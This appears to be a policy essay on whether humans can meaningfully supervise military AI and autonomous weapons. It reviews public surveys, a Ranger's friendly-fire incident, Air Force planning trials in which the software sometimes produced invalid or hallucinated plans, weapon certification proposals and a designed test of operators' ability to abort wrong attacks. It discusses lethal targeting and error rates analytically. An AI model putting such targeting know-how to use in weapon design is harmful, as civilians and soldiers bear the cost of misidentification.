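In autumn 2025 opinion shifted, and most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would only help the enemy. Different officers may have taken the course by then, so this doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. Turunen and Keinonen had also told everyone to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons to object.

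### The public in nine countries

The public is more accepting of military AI than campaigns against "killer robots" might suggest. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

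| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. On a scale from 1 to 7, that system's average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper wrongly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The question described a defense system, so a weapon sent out to hunt for targets might have been rated lower.

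People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, and each point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to letting machines kill had almost no association with support across the six uses. The association was stronger for the fully autonomous lethal system, but perceived benefits were still more than four times as strongly associated with support.

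People who saw more risk in AI also supported its military use more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind an enemy that has AI, or regard it as important for both good and ill. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That could also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and it may have made the effect of moral opposition look smaller than it is.

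These results are of limited use for deciding who should supervise a weapon. The two examples labeled "human in the loop" describe software that gives advice, and neither includes a person who approves each attack. None of the six questions specifies what the human knows, so a respondent who wanted human control might have been imagining an experienced officer or someone with no relevant training. The survey also predates the war in Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, which may have changed some people's views.

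### A Ranger who fired on the wrong position

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 he led a platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had taken casualties. Intercepted radio traffic indicated the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

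Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he would not let it decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. But a child crouching by a road in wartime might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge intent from behavior and context, while software compares what it detects with patterns it has learned. He doesn't think more data or computing power will overcome this difference in close combat.

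Ramos's mistake weakens this argument less than it seems to. A machine with the same intercepts and reports might well have chosen the same target, perhaps sooner. Ramos also immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His superiors could ask him what he had seen and why he had believed it, and hold him to account for the answer, which nobody can do with a weapon, however accurate it is.

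But his case doesn't support the idea that experience protects against such errors. Ramos had elite soldiers and air support, and had already been through hours of fighting that day, yet he still trusted reports that agreed with one another. The reports may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to think they see one. If three reports are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times if they are independent, but once in ten if the second and third merely follow the first.

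Because the reports were all consistent, a machine could have contradicted them only if it had information Ramos lacked, such as the position of every Ranger on the ridge. With that information, a newly trained lieutenant could probably have stopped the attack too.

One incident can't show how often Ramos was right, and he may have held fire correctly many times. The incident does fit the wider pattern of misidentification that CNA found in Afghanistan. His experience makes him a good witness to close combat but gives him no special authority on what software will be able to recognize. He may also be too confident about targets in the sky, given the mistakes of the Patriot and Vincennes crews.

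### A general who expects machines to do better

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed weapons could identify targets more reliably than people because they don't get tired, hungry, frightened or vengeful. An unmanned aircraft can also usually stay over a target longer than a manned one, which leaves more time to confirm the target. He opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because he expects Russia and China to build them anyway.

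Some of this fits Ramos's case well, because he had been fighting for twenty hours and Heller's evidence on Rangers suggests that exhaustion can badly impair a soldier's thinking. But rested people can also misread a target, as the Predator crew in Nevada did after watching three vehicles for hours. Deptula gives no error rates for autonomous weapons, so his claim that they would misidentify fewer targets is a forecast. He also argues that these weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon can select targets and still choose badly.

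Deptula's best example comes from his command of the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces had placed air-defense weapons next to legally protected sites, so he ordered attacks with inert bombs, which carry no explosive and destroy a target by hitting it. This is good evidence that accuracy can spare civilians. But a person had to realize that a bomb without explosives would be enough, which took knowledge of both the weapon and the law. Making the bomb more autonomous might have improved its accuracy without leading anyone to that idea.

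Deptula also says that autonomous weapons can achieve these benefits when "experienced operators well versed in the laws of armed conflict" use them. Although he defends autonomy, he does not assume that anyone could use the weapons well. He doesn't say whether the operators' experience has to include combat. He and Ramos disagree most about ground combat, since Ramos already accepts that machines may select targets in the air and at sea.

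Other supporters of autonomy want to keep soldiers out of combat, a reason that has little to do with whether people or machines have better judgment. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukraine's military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers in direct combat, partly because it has too few soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukraine's front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defense minister, wanted to move drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. The first step protects operators without taking away their judgment, since an operator in Lviv can still refuse to attack as long as the link to the drone holds.

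## How human control is tested before and after a weapon is fielded

Tests could show how often a person would stop a wrong attack, which surveys can't. Armed forces already test autonomous weapons in several ways before fielding them, and to some extent afterwards. Most of these tests measure how well the machine works or confirm that a trained person is at the controls, and very few count the mistakes that the person catches.

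### Lawyers, engineers, crews and certificates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges governments that develop or buy a new weapon to review whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Reviewers consider how the army means to use the weapon and whether troops can direct it at a military target. They usually assume that the operator will perform as intended. Lawyers might accept the munition at the garage because an operator will check each image, without knowing how often operators notice a drilling truck. In 2017 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, gave the UN's experts a discussion paper on evaluating the capacity for meaningful human control in these reviews. A measured catch rate would be good evidence of that capacity.

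Engineers then verify the machine itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those the software learned from, so that developers can't tune the software to pass. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes another method, in which a tool keeps changing a simulated scene to find the conditions where the software performs worst. Engineers have tried it on automatic emergency brakes for cars, but not yet on military software under jamming. Such a search might have exposed the problem with folded masts, but only if the simulator had included a drilling truck.

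These methods measure only the machine. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations.

Operational tests come closest to measuring human control, because they put the weapon in the hands of users under realistic conditions. The manual tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Testers must also evaluate the user's "ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". But the main text of the manual sets no passing standard and doesn't specify what background the users should have, so a test team could satisfy it with unusually good operators or with a few incidents in which somebody reacted in time. The manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover language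 models like the one used with Maven in Iran.

Test teams also lack good measures of human performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters, and applying such measures to large groups of systems takes a lot of time and money. Still, tests with crews can reveal problems that certification would not. Patriot crews repeated the mistakes of 2003 in operational tests, even after the Army had added those cases to their courses.

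Certification applies to the operator. In 2021 the American delegation told the UN that personnel should "be certified by relevant authorities". Deveraux wants the Army to give certified operators a skill code separate from the one it already gives engineers of autonomous systems, and to assign AI specialists to advise them. Whether his graded practice missions would measure control depends on what the examiners include in them. If a candidate runs ten missions with a machine that makes no mistakes, the examiners learn that she can operate it but not whether she would stop it if it did make one.

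Testing has to continue after the weapon enters service, because both the software and its use change. The manual requires testers to watch for declining performance, record unexpected results, and support ways of returning to an earlier version. Crews also find new uses for equipment. The guidebook gives the example of aircrews who learned to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets, against moving vehicles. If crews found a new use for an autonomous weapon, the original tests might no longer apply.

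Operators' knowledge can go out of date in the same way. Sofia and colleagues expect military AI models to change within days or even hours, while the vehicles that carry them last for decades. An operator may learn that the munition confuses folded masts with launchers, and then a software update may correct that error and introduce another. Her certificate would still be valid, but part of what she learned would be wrong.

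### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared people's decisions with a machine's. The trials tested planning software and involved no autonomous weapons. In DASH 2, that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for each target. In DASH 3, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on a wider range of problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy ship adrift without power.

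| | DASH 2, official account | DASH 2, a general's account | DASH 3, official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's speed | Not given | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's speed | Under 10 seconds | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's plans | Accuracy "on par" with the software's | Not given | 48% valid |
| Software's plans | One tool 70% valid | Not all workable | Best tool 97% valid |

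The official account of DASH 2 is Henley's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Robert Claude, the general who worked on the program, told reporters the same month that some of the software's plans weren't completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reported hallucinations, or invented output, in its headline. These accounts don't strictly contradict the official one, since software can make serious mistakes and still be as accurate as people who make just as many. But a commander who read only "on par" would think better of the software than one who heard Claude.

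The general described subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense points out that these are harder to catch than absurd errors and take more expertise to correct. A novice might well reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission but approve one that relies on a camera that can't see through cloud.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, the best tool's plans were valid twice as often as people's, and that the organizers observed no hallucinations. However, the first result compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The organizers also simulated bad weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the software may have had little chance to repeat the kind of error the general had described.

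Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, added other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about twenty pages of background beforehand, and the people forgot some of it, which put them at a disadvantage to the software. The company with the 97 percent score had cleaned up all the briefing data so that its tool could read them. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing a plan is only one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

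AI has improved quickly since then, so newer tools would probably do better. The published accounts of the trials give the speed, quantity and quality of plans, but they omit what matters most for supervision, which is how many of the software's bad plans people rejected and how many good ones they threw out. People who can write a valid plan only half the time might still recognize a bad one, because checking is often easier than writing.

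The break-even rule shows why that number is needed. With a tool that is right 70 percent of the time, a supervisor improves total accuracy if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. With a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, they must be more than 32 times as likely. A wrong rejection does less harm if the software offers nine other plans, so the real requirement would be lower. An officer who improves the results of one company's tool could therefore worsen those of a more accurate tool from another company.

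### Certifying the weapon instead

If people are so unreliable under pressure, an army might do better to certify the weapon. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues for replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

She begins with two American mistakes. In 1994, the pilots of two F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse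 about 500 yards away. The fighter pilots had to identify a moving target quickly, while the planners of the embassy strike had a fixed target and time to check it. The bomber's crew was unlikely to discover the mistake in the last minutes.

In a 2019 essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions. She would therefore require two certifications. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate, and the weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove that it can identify and attack such a target better than people do in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it responds to new events within the rules of engagement and resists hacking. She would end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.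 She thinks launching a weapon that passed could be more ethical than leaving the job to people who are likely to err.

In her view, the Tomahawk already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. Much then depends on the other certificate, for the target, because a more accurate missile would still have hit the school in Minab. People also make that check, and an army would have to test them as carefully as it tests the weapon's operators.

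Moving targets are harder. In 2019, Cummings called software that recognizes them "deeply flawed", citing programs that misidentified a school bus or a fire truck in an unusual position. She expected no solution soon, and conceded that engineers did not know how to test these systems for errors, especially in unforeseen conditions. Both sides in Ukraine now use such software, but nobody has shown that it meets her standard.

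This is the main objection to her proposal, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook suggests it is serious. Weather, terrain, civilians, friendly troops and enemy tricks can combine in "billions to trillions" of ways. Testers can sample these conditions instead of trying them all. To be 95 percent sure that a weapon chooses wrongly in fewer than one in a hundred attacks, they need about 300 trials without an error. The result applies only to conditions like those sampled, and the enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones.

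The objection applies to people too, since no course prepares an operator for every battlefield, although a person may have knowledge the machine lacks. Certifying that a weapon performs better than humans "in similar circumstances" also requires a human error rate for comparison, and for most kinds of attack no army has published one.

### Override controls

Even a certified weapon may need a way for someone to stop it. Sofia and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that human control is a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". They mean that designers know an operator must be able to intervene, override and abort, but haven't shown that the controls and displays for doing so work with real operators on realistic missions.

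The white paper proposes to close this gap in 2029 and 2030 with studies that only defense agencies can run, because only they have the operators. Before these studies begin, the software has to show operators enough of its reasoning for them to judge a decision. The abort command also has to reach the weapon over the kind of radio link it would have in combat, because a control tested over a perfect laboratory link might be useless under jamming.

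fortiss develops some of the tools that the white paper recommends and offers itself as a technical partner, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It also treats meaningful human control as something the law already requires, which several governments dispute. Its judgment about the interface is nonetheless believable. Armies have tried override controls with real crews, Patriot's among them, and the results weren't reassuring.

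The schedule is more questionable because it puts operators last, after the engineers have built the testing methods and the certification process. Ding complained that operators tried Patriot and Aegis only when the equipment was too expensive to change. Testing a rough version of the abort control on twenty soldiers in a simulator this year might avoid a lot of redesign in 2030.

### A test of the supervisor

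None of these tests would show whether someone without combat training can supervise an autonomous weapon. An army could find out by extending the comparison of veterans and non-veterans to a full watch at the console.

A study of how operators' backgrounds affect their control of a weapon would need four groups of 36 people: soldiers who have fought, soldiers who have trained for combat but never fought, civilian targeting analysts, and civilians with no military or targeting background. All of them would take the same four-week course on the weapon and pass the same exam, so that differences in knowledge of the system could not explain the results. They would also take tests of attention and reasoning beforehand, so that the researchers could adjust for selection effects.

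Each person would then stand ten six-hour watches, supervising simulated munitions that attack unless someone aborts. Each watch would include about ten attacks at irregular times, sometimes after two hours with none. The operator would have twenty seconds to decide whether to abort each one. On average, one attack in ten would be against a wrong target, the error rate +972 reported for Lavender, but the number would vary so that operators couldn't predict the next one. In some watches the radio link would be slow or fail. The correct targets would include some odd-looking launchers, to identify operators who abort whenever they feel uneasy.

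The planted errors should differ in what it takes to notice them. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system, automation bias and poor situational awareness among the ways a person can lose control of a weapon. The drilling truck tests knowledge of the system, because someone who knows about the folded masts will look more closely. A clear picture of an ambulance labeled as a launcher tests for automation bias, because anyone who looks at the picture should see the mistake. To test situational awareness, the software could correctly identify a launcher that its crew has just abandoned next to a line of refugees. The test also needs scenes in which combat experience ought to help, such as a truck whose crew is behaving nothing like a rocket crew. If veterans do no better on those scenes, their experience probably won't help elsewhere either.

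The researchers would record the catch rate and the false-veto rate for each group and each kind of error, along with how long operators took and whether the abort command arrived in time. After every abort, and after a random sample of the attacks they let through, operators would give their reason in a sentence. An operator who stops the attack on the drilling truck because "the mast is wrong for a launcher" will probably do it again, while one who stops it because the picture was blurry may have been lucky.

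Each group would face about 360 wrong attacks, as in the simpler comparison of veterans and non-veterans, and 3,240 right ones. With four groups, the researchers would also have to decide beforehand which two they most want to compare.

The course would take about 23,000 hours of people's time and the watches about 8,600. At an assumed $100 an hour, the army would spend $3.2 million on that time, roughly the price of three Tomahawk missiles at Cummings's figure of about $1 million each. The simulator, the instructors and the people who write the scenes would cost extra.

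Realism makes the test expensive. If the weapon errs only once in a hundred attacks, rather than once in ten, each operator would have to stand 100 watches to see as many errors. That would take twenty weeks at five watches a week and raise the total cost to about $11 million. The longer test may be worth running for at least some operators, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. A catch rate measured with one error in ten attacks could therefore overstate every operator's performance.

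The test could not reproduce some conditions of war, however much was spent on it. Participants would know that nobody was going to die, and they would expect planted errors, which would probably make them more alert than a crew after months of quiet. They also would not have senior officers pressing them to fire. And researchers can plant only errors they have thought of, while the dangerous ones in war may be those that nobody foresaw. An army could reduce this last problem by collecting real mistakes from the field and adding them to the test every few months.

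The results would apply only to one operator role and one weapon. Analysts who review files would need a version of the test that allows half an hour per target instead of twenty seconds, which would take about 1,800 hours of review for each group. After a major software update, the army would have to repeat at least the scenes that test knowledge of the system, since the updated software might recognize drilling trucks correctly but mistake something else for a launcher.
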